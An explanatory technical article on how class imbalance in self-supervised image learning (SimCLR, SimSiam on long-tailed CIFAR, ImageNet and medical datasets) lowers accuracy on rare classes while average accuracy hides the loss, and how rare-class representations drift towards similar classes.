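# Class imbalance in self-supervised learning and the performance it hides on rare classes

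## What is self-supervised learning, and where does it assume that classes are equally common?

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. For photographs, the task is often to recognise that two altered copies came from the same original. Nobody has to write down what the photograph shows, so researchers can train on far more images than they could afford to label. A much smaller labelled set is then enough to turn the trained model into a classifier.

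Researchers developed most of these methods on benchmarks in which every class has the same number of images, or nearly so. In most other image collections, a few classes supply most of the images and a long tail of other classes supplies the rest, which is called class imbalance. This is a concern because a model can do well on a balanced benchmark, and well on average, while doing badly on a class it had few examples of. Whether the usual tests would reveal this depends on where in the procedure researchers have assumed that classes are equally common.

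### How SimCLR trains an encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the image's representation. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the vector has 2,048 entries. Two images can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

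An augmentation is a random change to an image, such as cropping it, flipping it left to right or shifting its colours, that should leave its subject recognisable. Each altered copy is called a view of the image.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) combined these parts in a method called SimCLR. It is the standard example of contrastive learning, which draws two views of one image together and pushes different images apart. Each training step augments every image in a batch of N twice, giving 2N views. The encoder turns each view into a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a second vector z. The loss applies to z, but after training the projection head is discarded and h is kept for later use. Chen and colleagues found that using a projection head in this way made the representations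 substantially better.

For a view i whose partner from the same image is j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine. The name for this is NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Views i and j are the positive pair. The sum in the denominator runs over every view in the batch except i itself, that is, over the partner j and over 2(N − 1) negatives, which are the views of all the other images. The loss is small when the partner is much closer to i than the negatives are. It amounts to a multiple-choice test: with 512 images in the batch, the encoder has to make the right partner stand out among 1,023 candidates. The step averages the loss over all 2N views and adjusts the weights of both networks to lower it.

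The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose view i has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with some negative. At τ = 0.5, the value used in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), the partner's term is about 2.2 times as large as the negative's. At τ = 0.1, it is about 55 times as large, and the loss depends mostly on the few negatives closest to view i.

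The formula contains no class labels. Every other image in the batch is a negative, even if it belongs to the same class, so in a balanced batch with ten classes about a tenth of a truck's negatives are other trucks. Nothing in the loss groups trucks together, so if they still end up near one another, it is because they look alike after cropping and recolouring.

SimSiam, the method introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), uses no negatives. It passes one view's output through an additional small network, the predictor, and trains the result to match the other view's output, which is treated as a constant in that step (a "stop-gradient"). Giving every image the same vector would minimize this loss. This happened when Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, and accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 classes, fell from 67.7% to 0.1%.

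### The linear probe

To measure how good a representation is, researchers freeze the encoder and use labels to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. For each class c, the probe computes a score, w_c · h + b_c, from the representation h, a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c. It predicts the class with the highest score. The probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so its success depends on how well the encoder has already separated them.

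The probe is still the standard test, and on balanced data it makes self-supervised learning look nearly as good as supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues reached 94.0% with a linear probe on SimCLR representations, against 95.1% for a network trained with labels from the start. Both figures are averages over ten classes, so the 1.1-point gap does not show how accuracy differed on any one class.

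### CIFAR-10 and its long-tailed version

Much of this research uses a small dataset called CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither. Mistaking an automobile for a truck is therefore a real error by the model, not the result of a vague label.

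To study imbalance under control, researchers cut the training set down. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, introduced the usual recipe, which shrinks the classes along an exponential curve. In the notation of *ELF* (2020), a paper on long-tailed classification, class c keeps

$$n_c = n\mu^c, \qquad c = 0, 1, \dots, 9$$

images, with n = 5,000 and μ chosen to give the desired imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. For a ratio of 100, μ has to be 100 to the power −1/9, or about 0.5995, so each class is about three-fifths the size of the one before. With the classes in their official order and the sizes rounded down, CIFAR-10-LT looks like this:

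| Class | Training images | Share of the dataset | Expected number in a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% | 206 |
| automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% | 124 |
| bird | 1,796 | 14.5% | 74 |
| cat | 1,077 | 8.7% | 44 |
| deer | 645 | 5.2% | 27 |
| dog | 387 | 3.1% | 16 |
| frog | 232 | 1.9% | 10 |
| horse | 139 | 1.1% | 6 |
| ship | 83 | 0.7% | 3 |
| truck | 50 | 0.4% | 2 |

The class sizes add up to 12,406, the total that *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives for this ratio. The three largest classes hold 79% of the images, and the three smallest hold about 2%.

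Recent papers still use this recipe. *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026) uses ratios of 100, 50 and 10, and *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) cuts CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, along the same kind of curve. Some papers invert the ratio, so the 0.01 in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2022) corresponds to a ratio of 100 here.

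Datasets with the same ratio can still differ, though. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) cut a single class to 1% of its images and left the other nine whole. That also gives a ratio of 100, but the rare class makes up only 50 of 45,050 images, or 0.1%. They trained SimCLR and SimSiam on such data and count both as contrastive learning, although SimSiam does not push the representations of different images apart.

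Cutting a dataset to make it long-tailed also makes it smaller, and a smaller dataset gives worse representations whatever its balance. In *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore paired each long-tailed dataset with a class-balanced sample of the same total size, about 1,240 images per class for CIFAR-10-LT. They also repeated the experiments on five different long-tailed samples to reduce the effect of chance in the sampling.

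### Five places where balance can enter

The assumption that classes are equally common can appear in the pretraining data, the mini-batches and the objective, the theory, the labels for the probe, and the test set. Most experiments drop one of these assumptions and keep the others.

The assumption that classes are equally common is easy to see in the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers mostly train self-supervised methods on curated, balanced datasets. CIFAR-10 is exactly balanced, and ImageNet is nearly so. Cui and colleagues report that ImageNet's largest class is 1.78 times the size of its smallest, while the ratio is 500 in the 2018 version of iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. Balanced pretraining data can hide how an encoder treats a class with only a few dozen images, because the data contain no such class.

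Liu and colleagues point out that collecting a balanced dataset requires labels, which defeats the purpose of learning without them. To balance CIFAR-10-LT by discarding images, someone would have to keep 50 from each class and discard the other 11,906, which requires knowing the class of each image. Adding more trucks would likewise require finding images of trucks. Without labels, one cannot even know in advance whether a collection is imbalanced. CIFAR-10 is balanced only because its images were labelled first. It is a labelled subset of a much larger collection of tiny images, and its classes remain equally common when researchers drop the labels to train "without supervision".

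Balancing a dataset may not require full labels, but it still requires some knowledge of the classes, such as the search terms that returned each image. Balance also depends on which list of classes is used. For example, equal numbers of automobiles and trucks do not guarantee equal numbers of sedans and SUVs.

Mini-batches inherit the class balance of the data, and SimCLR compares each image only with the others in its batch. A batch of 512 drawn at random from CIFAR-10-LT contains on average 206 airplanes and two trucks, and about one batch in eight contains no trucks. The training objective may also favour groups of equal size. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several common objectives, including SimCLR's under some assumptions, have a uniform cluster prior, a bias towards features that split the data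 into equal groups. SwAV, which clusters images as it trains, makes this bias explicit through a constraint, described by Chen and He, that divides each batch evenly among the clusters. When batches are balanced, the classes themselves form groups of equal size, which can hide a conflict between such an objective and a rare class.

Some of the theory also assumes that classes are equally common. One example is work on neural collapse, where all the representations within a class converge to a single point. Maity and colleagues note that the earlier analysis of contrastive learning they build on assumed balanced data, and that the collapsed points then form a simplex, a symmetric figure in which every class is equally far from every other. With ten classes, the cosine between any two points is −1/9. Truck is then as far from automobile as from frog, so a theory of this kind can hide a rare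 class moving towards a similar one.

The labels for the probe are easier to overlook because they are introduced after self-supervised training ends. Jiang and colleagues trained the encoder on the long-tailed data, trained the linear classifier on a balanced labelled set, and measured accuracy on the test set. By default, the balanced set is the full dataset from which they cut the long-tailed one. With the class sizes above, the truck class has 50 images in pretraining and 5,000 labelled images in the probe. Liu and colleagues also use the full training set for the probe.

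This design makes sense because, with balanced labels, any difference between two probes must come from the encoders. But somebody with few pictures of trucks will usually also have few labelled trucks. A large balanced probe set can also hide damage to the representation by making up for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as the intuition behind a result on ImageNet. The gap between common and rare classes was slight when the probe used all the labels, and much wider in a few-shot probe, which uses 1% of them. On CIFAR-10, 1% is about 50 labelled images per class.

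Cui and colleagues left the test set unchanged when they cut the training data, and later work on long-tailed CIFAR generally does the same. Each class of CIFAR-10 therefore keeps its 1,000 test images, and overall accuracy is the mean of the ten class accuracies. This gives rare classes more weight than they would have in a test set with the training proportions. If accuracy on trucks falls from 90% to 60% and nothing else changes, the average drops by 3 points on the balanced test set, but would drop by only 0.12 points on one with the proportions of CIFAR-10-LT. However, the average would also drop by 3 points if every class lost 3 points, so it can hide whether the loss was shared or fell on one class.

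Reporting accuracy for each class removes that ambiguity but introduces another, because some classes are harder than others regardless of how many images they have. When Jiang and colleagues trained SimCLR on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy averaged 91.16%, with a standard deviation of 6.37 points between classes. A low score for a rare class is therefore weak evidence of harm from imbalance unless it is compared with the score for the same class after pretraining on the dataset's balanced counterpart.

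## How much accuracy do rare classes lose, and does the average show it?

In published experiments with SimCLR, rare classes lose between almost zero and 17 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same classes in a balanced dataset, while average accuracy often barely changes. The measured loss depends on the dataset and on how many labels the probe receives, which largely explains why an early study found little cause for concern.

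### The claim that contrastive features are balanced

Kang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning*, trained models on datasets that ranged from balanced to long-tailed. Supervised models lost a lot of accuracy as the imbalance grew, while contrastive methods "perform stably well even when the datasets are heavily imbalanced". Kang and colleagues called the contrastive models' feature space balanced, meaning a linear classifier can separate every class about equally well.

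*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) still repeats the claim that contrastive learning gives a balanced feature space and stable performance under severe imbalance, though it adds that features learned without labels separate the classes poorly. In *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to explain Kang and colleagues' observation by relating the contrastive loss to a supervised loss on the hidden classes. For losses of SimCLR's type, they prove that this supervised loss approximates balanced softmax, which corrects a classifier for class frequencies. The proof gives a reason to expect less harm from imbalance, but it does not measure how much accuracy a real encoder loses.

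Jiang and colleagues repeated the early experiments on ImageNet-LT (a long-tailed subset of ImageNet) and iNaturalist and got the same results. They still thought it premature to call contrastive learning immune to imbalance, because the features it learned on other datasets were clearly unbalanced. The two papers also make different comparisons. Kang and colleagues compared contrastive learning with supervised learning, but a method can handle imbalance much better than another and still do poorly on rare classes. Checking for this requires comparing the same method trained on imbalanced and balanced data.

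### Long-tailed data against a balanced counterpart

Jiang and colleagues made that comparison on five long-tailed datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used an imbalance ratio of 100 and split the classes by size into thirds called Many, Medium and Few. For ImageNet, Many means more than 100 training images in a class, Medium means 20 to 100, and Few means under 20.

Of the three ImageNet datasets, ImageNet-LT has 115,800 images, with 1,280 in its largest class and 5 in its smallest, a ratio of 256. ImageNet-LT-exp has the same ratio, but its class sizes follow an exponential curve and it has 229,700 images. ImageNet-100-LT has only 100 classes and about 12,200 images.

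Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy after pretraining on the balanced counterpart, followed by the accuracy after pretraining on the long-tailed data. The groups contain the same classes in both cases, which makes the comparison fair, but the "Few" classes are rare only in the long-tailed data. The last column is the difference between Many and Few.

| Dataset | Labels for the probe | Many | Medium | Few | Average | Gap |
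|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all | 82.93 → 78.18 | 81.53 → 76.23 | 77.49 → 71.37 | 80.88 → 75.55 | 5.44 → 6.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 77.14 → 76.07 | 74.25 → 67.97 | 71.47 → 54.21 | 74.57 → 67.08 | 5.67 → 21.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | all | 46.83 → 50.10 | 46.92 → 47.78 | 46.32 → 43.36 | 46.69 → 47.11 | 0.51 → 6.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 25.48 → 30.72 | 25.16 → 21.93 | 24.01 → 15.99 | 24.89 → 22.96 | 1.47 → 14.73 |
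| ImageNet-LT | all | 58.03 → 58.56 | 56.02 → 55.71 | 56.71 → 56.66 | 56.89 → 56.93 | 1.32 → 1.90 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1% | 29.26 → 31.36 | 26.97 → 26.21 | 27.82 → 27.21 | 27.97 → 28.33 | 1.44 → 4.15 |
| ImageNet-LT-exp | all | 57.46 → 58.37 | 57.70 → 56.97 | 57.02 → 56.27 | 57.42 → 57.43 | 0.44 → 2.10 |
| ImageNet-LT-exp | 1% | 32.31 → 35.98 | 32.91 → 29.56 | 32.17 → 28.02 | 32.45 → 32.12 | 0.14 → 7.96 |
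| ImageNet-100-LT | all | 68.87 → 69.54 | 66.33 → 63.71 | 61.85 → 59.69 | 66.74 → 65.46 | 7.02 → 9.85 |
| ImageNet-100-LT | 1% | 48.82 → 48.36 | 44.71 → 39.00 | 41.08 → 35.23 | 45.84 → 42.16 | 7.74 → 13.13 |

In all ten rows, accuracy on the rare classes (Few) falls by 0.05 to 17.26 points and the gap widens. Average accuracy still rises in four of them.

The largest loss is on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, where accuracy on Few drops 17.26 points, from 71.47% to 54.21%. The paper's tables are the better source for this few-shot loss, because its text gives it as 6.12 points, which is the loss in the linear probe with all the labels.

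CIFAR-10 with all the labels differs from the other rows. Every group loses about 5 or 6 points, including Many, whose classes had on average more than twice as many pretraining images as in the balanced counterpart, so the gap grows by only 1.4 points. A plausible reason is that the common classes also depend on features the encoder learns from other classes, and the long-tailed set had fewer images of those classes. In this row the average shows most of the loss on rare classes, falling by 5.33 points while Few loses 6.12.

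### How an average stays level while a gap opens

On CIFAR-100, the average hides the loss on rare classes. With all the labels, average accuracy rose from 46.69% with balanced data to 47.11% with imbalanced data, while accuracy on the rare classes (Few) fell by 2.96 points. The rise in the average is too small to mean much, because the spread across five samples of the dataset was 0.63 points around the first figure and 0.34 around the second.

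On a balanced test set, the change in the average is the change in each group weighted by its share of the classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \sum_g \frac{K_g}{K}\,\Delta_g$$

where K is the number of classes, K_g is the number in group g and Δ_g is that group's change in accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 34 classes in Many and 33 in each of the other groups, which gives

$$0.34 \times 3.27 + 0.33 \times 0.86 - 0.33 \times 2.96 \approx 0.42.$$

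Of the 10,000 test images, the encoder trained on long-tailed data gets about 111 more right in the common classes, 28 more in the middling classes, and about 98 fewer in the rare classes, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. This isn't guaranteed, but it can easily happen when the total number of training images is fixed, because every image taken from a rare class goes to a common one, where it may improve accuracy.

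ImageNet-LT-exp with 1% of the labels is a more extreme case. Accuracy rises 3.67 points on the Many classes and falls 4.15 on the Few classes, so the gap between them grows from 0.14 points to 7.96, while the average falls by a third of a point.

Even when the average does fall, it can understate the loss on rare classes. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, the average falls by 7.49 points. The reported averages are consistent with groups of four, three and three classes, and with those weights the three classes in the Few group account for about 5.2 of those points, over two-thirds of the decline.

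### Why a probe with plentiful labels hides part of the damage

The same frozen representations give a gap of 6.81 points on CIFAR-10 when the probe is trained with all the labels and 21.86 points with 1% of them. The gap widens because accuracy on rare classes depends more on the probe's labels when the encoder was trained on long-tailed data. Removing 99% of the labels then lowers accuracy by 17.2 points on Few and only 2.1 on Many, compared with 6.0 and 5.8 points with the encoder from the balanced counterpart.

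A simplified model shows how plentiful labels could make up for a damaged encoder, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Suppose the representations of two classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, and that the centres of the clouds are a distance D apart. A classifier estimates each centre by averaging n labelled examples and draws a flat boundary halfway between the two estimates. Its accuracy is roughly

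$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The term 2d/n is the error in locating the centres, and it shrinks as labels are added.

The CIFAR experiments use ResNet-18, whose representations have length d = 512. At this length, if imbalance moves the two centres closer together, from D = 4 to D = 3, accuracy with 5,000 labels per class falls from 97.7% to 93.1%, a loss of 4.6 points. With 50 labels per class, the same damage to the representation lowers accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%, a loss of 11.1 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because real representations are not round clouds and a linear probe does not simply average examples. But a real probe also needs many labels when classes lie close together, because it has to place its boundary precisely.

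The right probe depends on what the encoder is for. If labels are easy to get for every class, the full probe is a fair test, and the loss on CIFAR-100 is about 3 points. If labels are scarce, the 8-point loss on the few-shot (1%) probe is more realistic. That figure may still understate the loss, because the 1% probe gives every class about the same number of labels.

### The near-null result on ImageNet-LT

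On ImageNet-LT with all the labels, the Few classes lose 0.05 points of accuracy compared with an encoder pretrained on about 116 images of every class. Each of these classes has fewer than 20 pretraining images. This result supports Kang and colleagues, who based their claim partly on ImageNet-LT. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since they agree on this dataset with this kind of probe.

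Losses are larger on the CIFAR datasets, which have an imbalance ratio of 100, than on ImageNet-LT, which has a ratio of 256. These ratios do not support one explanation from Jiang and colleagues, that the claim might hold for the moderate imbalance of existing benchmarks but fail under heavier imbalance.

The number of labels explains more. The full probe has about 1,300 labelled images per ImageNet class, and the few-shot probe has about 13. With 13, the gap on ImageNet-LT widens from 1.44 to 4.15 points, but mostly because Many gains 2.10 points. Few loses only 0.61, whereas the few-shot loss on CIFAR-100 was 8 points, so the number of labels cannot be the full explanation.

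Another possibility is that the model represents rare classes with features it learned from similar common ones. With 1,000 classes, the dataset contains many dog breeds that resemble a rare one. Jiang and colleagues built ImageNet-100-LT partly because they expected a dataset with fewer similar classes to be more vulnerable to imbalance, and Few does lose more there, 2.16 points with all the labels and 5.85 with 1%. But ImageNet-100-LT also has about a tenth as many images as ImageNet-LT, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The ImageNet figures have no measure of spread, so a half-point difference between two of them may be noise.

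A newer result makes the ImageNet-LT finding less secure. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, report a linear-probe gap of 8.47 points on ImageNet-LT for ordinary contrastive learning, compared with the 1.90 above. They group the classes differently, comparing the largest fifth with the smallest fifth, and give no matching result for balanced data, so some of the gap could exist because the classes in the smallest fifth are harder.

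### A second run, and other levels of imbalance

Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, repeated the CIFAR comparison before proposing their own remedy. They too trained SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of equal size, with an imbalance ratio of 100, and then trained the probe on all the labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when long-tailed data replaced balanced data.

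| Dataset | Study | Many | Medium | Few | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Jiang and colleagues | −4.75 | −5.30 | −6.12 | −5.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hoang and colleagues | −3.03 | −12.05 | −12.14 | −9.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Jiang and colleagues | +3.27 | +0.86 | −2.96 | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hoang and colleagues | +2.53 | −3.11 | −1.60 | −0.76 |

The main finding holds on CIFAR-100, though the details differ. Average accuracy changed by less than a point (from 48.41% to 47.65% in the second run), while the accuracy gap between the Many and Few classes widened from 1.4 to 5.5 points. In the second run, the medium-frequency classes lost more accuracy than the rare ones.

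On CIFAR-10, both studies found that imbalance lowers the average and widens the gap, but by different amounts. Hoang and colleagues found that the average fell from 84.62% with balanced pretraining to 75.34% with long-tailed pretraining. The gap grew by 9.1 points, from 3.1 to 12.2, compared with 1.4 points in the earlier study. The earlier study's average after long-tailed pretraining was almost the same, at 75.55%, so much of the difference in how far the average fell comes from the balanced runs, where Hoang and colleagues' average was nearly 4 points higher. They give no measure of spread, and with only three or four classes in a group, the results depend a good deal on which classes those are. It would be unwise to quote either study's figure as the effect of imbalance on CIFAR-10.

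Both studies used a single ratio for CIFAR. Results at several ratios are harder to interpret because the dataset shrinks as the ratio rises. *Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that SimCLR's average accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT falls from 55.7% at a ratio of 10 to 52.2% at 50 and 50.7% at 100. The dataset has about 19,600 images at a ratio of 10, and *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) gives a count of 10,847 at 100. Without a balanced dataset of the same size at each ratio, we can't tell how much of the 5-point fall is due to imbalance and how much to having fewer images.

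The gap between common and rare classes is somewhat more informative. Liao and colleagues measured it between the largest and smallest fifths of the classes:

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 79.25 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 50 | 75.58 | 3.92 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 74.24 | 5.69 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 51.21 | 2.45 |
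| CIFAR-100-LT | 50 | 49.32 | 4.95 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.12 | 7.11 |

The gap grows with the ratio on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the increases from one ratio to the next are about as large as the spread between runs, around 1 point, so only the overall trend is clear. The trend is clearer on CIFAR-100, where each fifth contains 20 classes. Unlike the gap, the CIFAR-10 average changes most at low ratios, falling almost 12 points between ratios of 1 and 10 and only 5 more between 10 and 100. The early drop is probably due to the loss of images, since the standard recipe leaves about 20,400 of the original 50,000 at a ratio of 10.

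Absolute accuracies also vary between studies. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, Zhou and colleagues report 50.7% and Jiang and colleagues report 47.11%. That difference is larger than most changes in average accuracy discussed here, so a balanced result from one paper cannot serve as the baseline for a long-tailed result from another.

### Classes of equal size do not perform equally

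Jiang and colleagues found Few 5.44 points behind Many even in the balanced CIFAR-10 runs. Imbalance cannot have caused that gap. The classes in Few were harder on average, so the 6.81-point gap after long-tailed pretraining should not be attributed to imbalance alone.

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, SimCLR's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.37 points between classes. Accuracy would vary by about that much if, for instance, half the classes scored 97.5% and the other half 84.8%. On the full CIFAR-100, the average was 62.84% and the standard deviation 14.94 points. These differences between classes are larger than most of the losses that imbalance causes, and they occur in the balanced benchmarks that researchers normally use, where a single average hides them.

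Class difficulty probably also explains why accuracy on Few varied so much in the balanced CIFAR-10 runs. Its standard deviation across the five samples of the dataset was 5.09 points, compared with only 0.16 for the average. The tail probably contained different classes in each sample. A study that always puts the same three classes in the tail would not show this variation, and could easily mistake a hard class for one harmed by imbalance, or miss the harm to an easy class.

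Rare classes can even score higher than common ones. Places-LT is a dataset of scene photographs whose largest class has 4,980 images and whose smallest has 5. All four methods that Hoang and colleagues compared on it did best on the rare classes. The weakest of the four scored 40.21% on the common classes (Many) and 50.51% on the rare ones (Few). Imbalance may have done no harm here, or the rare scenes may be so easy to recognise that they would have scored even higher with balanced pretraining. A comparison with balanced pretraining could settle this, but it is missing.

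### When the test set is imbalanced as well

The CIFAR test sets are balanced, so every class counts equally in the average. Outside such benchmarks, test sets often have the same imbalance as the training data. Rare classes then contribute little to the average, so it can stay high even when accuracy on them is poor.

DermaMNIST, a medical dataset of skin images in seven classes, is a good example. Sharma, Kodi and Padmanabhan (2026), in *A Self Supervised Learning Framework for Imbalanced Medical Imaging Datasets*, give its imbalance ratio as 58.66 and report an accuracy of 77.85% for their own method, the best of the nine they tested. They also published the full table of right and wrong predictions, from which one can work out the accuracy for each class:

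| Class number | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,341 | 1,258 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 223 | 93 | 41.7% |
| 2 | 220 | 101 | 45.9% |
| 1 | 103 | 59 | 57.3% |
| 0 | 66 | 25 | 37.9% |
| 6 | 29 | 20 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 2,005 | 1,561 | 77.9% |

The most common class makes up 1,341 of the 2,005 test images, so a program that assigned every image to that class would score 66.9%. SimCLR scored 74.22%. BYOL, which trains without negatives, scored 68.60%, less than 2 points better than the program.

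The best method's accuracy is 52.5% when every class counts equally, about 25 points below the published figure. If it got every image of the rarest class wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by a quarter of a point. Sharma and colleagues describe the method's performance as stable across frequent and rare classes, which is hard to reconcile with per-class accuracies that range from 93.8% to 21.7%. The model assigned more class 4 images to the common class (98) than to class 4 (93).

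These figures show that overall accuracy reveals little about six of the seven classes, but they do not show how much of the problem comes from imbalanced pretraining. There is no comparison with balanced pretraining, and the probe's labels are also imbalanced. Rarity does not predict the accuracy ranking very well either, since the second-rarest class has the second-highest accuracy.

This can happen even when the imbalance is not extreme. RetinaMNIST, a set of eye images from the same collection, has five classes and an imbalance ratio of only 7.36. The best method scored 56.75% overall, or 40.8% with the classes counted equally. It recognised 4 of 46 images in one class and 1 of 20 in another. Always naming the most common class would score 43.5% overall, and two of the nine methods did worse.

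## Where do the representations of a rare CIFAR-10 class go?

The rare class's representations move towards the common class it most resembles. When Maity and colleagues cut CIFAR-10's automobiles to 50 images, the average distance between automobiles and trucks in the encoder's output shrank by 22%. Accuracy figures cannot show this shift because they measure only how many images a probe gets wrong, not where the encoder placed them.

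### One rare class at a time

Maity and colleagues first trained a ResNet-34 with SimCLR on the full, balanced training set. They then cut one class to a random 1% of its images and trained again with the same settings. They did this for each of the ten classes, and the SimCLR results cover ten repetitions.

This design avoids two problems of the long-tailed experiments. The training set shrinks by only about a tenth, so having less data overall can explain little of any change. The design also compares a class with itself, so differences in difficulty between classes do not confound the comparison.

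### The representation-harm ratio

The measure starts from cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. For an encoder f, the mean distance between classes l and m is

$$\delta(l,m;f) = \frac{1}{n_l n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_m}\left\{1-\cos\big(f(x_{l,i}),\,f(x_{m,j})\big)\right\}$$

where n_l and n_m are the numbers of images in the two classes, and the sums run over every pair with one image from each. The representation-harm ratio divides this distance by the same distance in the balanced model:

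$$\mathrm{RH}(l,m;k) = \frac{\delta(l,m;f_k)}{\delta(l,m;f_{\mathrm{bal}})}$$

Here f_k is the encoder from the run in which class k was rare, and in the results below k is always one of the two classes in the pair. A ratio of 1 means the classes are as far apart as they would have been with balanced data. A ratio below 1 means they are closer together, so a lower ratio means more harm.

For example, two automobiles and two trucks make four automobile-truck pairs. Suppose the balanced encoder gives these pairs cosines of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The distances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.5. If the encoder trained on few automobiles gives cosines of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.54, the mean distance is 0.39, and the ratio is 0.39 / 0.5 = 0.78. The typical angle between an automobile and a truck falls from about 60 degrees to about 52.

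This example uses the ratio Maity and colleagues found for automobiles and trucks, but the distances are invented because their paper gives only the ratios.

### Results for six classes

The ICLR 2024 slides for *An Investigation of Representation & Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* give the ratios for six classes. Each row shows a run in which the class on the left was rare.

| Rare class | airplane | ship | automobile | truck | deer | horse |
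|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1.077 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| ship | 0.887 | 1.154 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| automobile | 0.935 | 0.914 | 1.041 | 0.780 | 1.012 | 1.008 |
| truck | 0.950 | 0.916 | 0.832 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.982 |
| deer | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.006 | 1.126 | 0.953 |
| horse | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.010 | 0.993 | 0.852 | 1.068 |

In every row, the lowest ratio is with the class that Maity and colleagues regard as similar. Automobiles and trucks are both road vehicles, airplanes and ships usually appear against blue sky or water, and deer and horses are mammals that usually appear against green backgrounds. The ratio for automobiles is 0.78 with trucks and 0.914 with ships, the next lowest. That difference is far larger than the reported margins, which are all between 0.006 and 0.016.

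Airplane is the weakest case. Its ratio is 0.94 with ship, 0.962 with truck and 0.973 with deer, so a rare airplane class moves slightly towards all the other classes and only a little more towards ship.

How much closer two classes move also depends on which one is rare. Cutting the horse images from 5,000 to 50 brings the horse and deer representations 15% closer, while making the same cut to deer brings them only 5% closer. Class size therefore cannot explain the difference.

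Rare automobiles and rare trucks also move 5% to 9% closer to ships and airplanes, not just to their closest partner. Rare deer and horses stay within about 1% of their original distance from all four vehicles. They serve as a control, since an encoder that had simply squeezed all its representations together would have lowered every ratio.

The choice of similar pairs is less well supported. Maity and colleagues justify their pairs by describing the pictures and offer no separate measure, such as how often the balanced model confuses two classes. The main results cover six classes and leave out cat and dog, the pair most people would probably name first. The ratios for the other four classes appear only in an appendix. In the main text, Maity and colleagues describe dog as "arguably disconnected from other classes", which is surprising because the dataset also contains cats.

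### SimSiam and a milder cut

Maity and colleagues also ran the experiment three times with SimSiam. The ratios for automobile and truck were 0.834 and 0.882. They give a single ratio for each of the other pairs: 0.878 for airplane and ship, and 0.827 for deer and horse.

The SimSiam replication shows that a rare class can drift towards a similar one even without negatives, when nothing in the loss pushes different images apart. An explanation that depends on such pushing would therefore be incomplete. The order of the pairs changes, with deer and horse now the closest, but this is weak evidence because there were only three repetitions and the two methods ran on unrelated public implementations.

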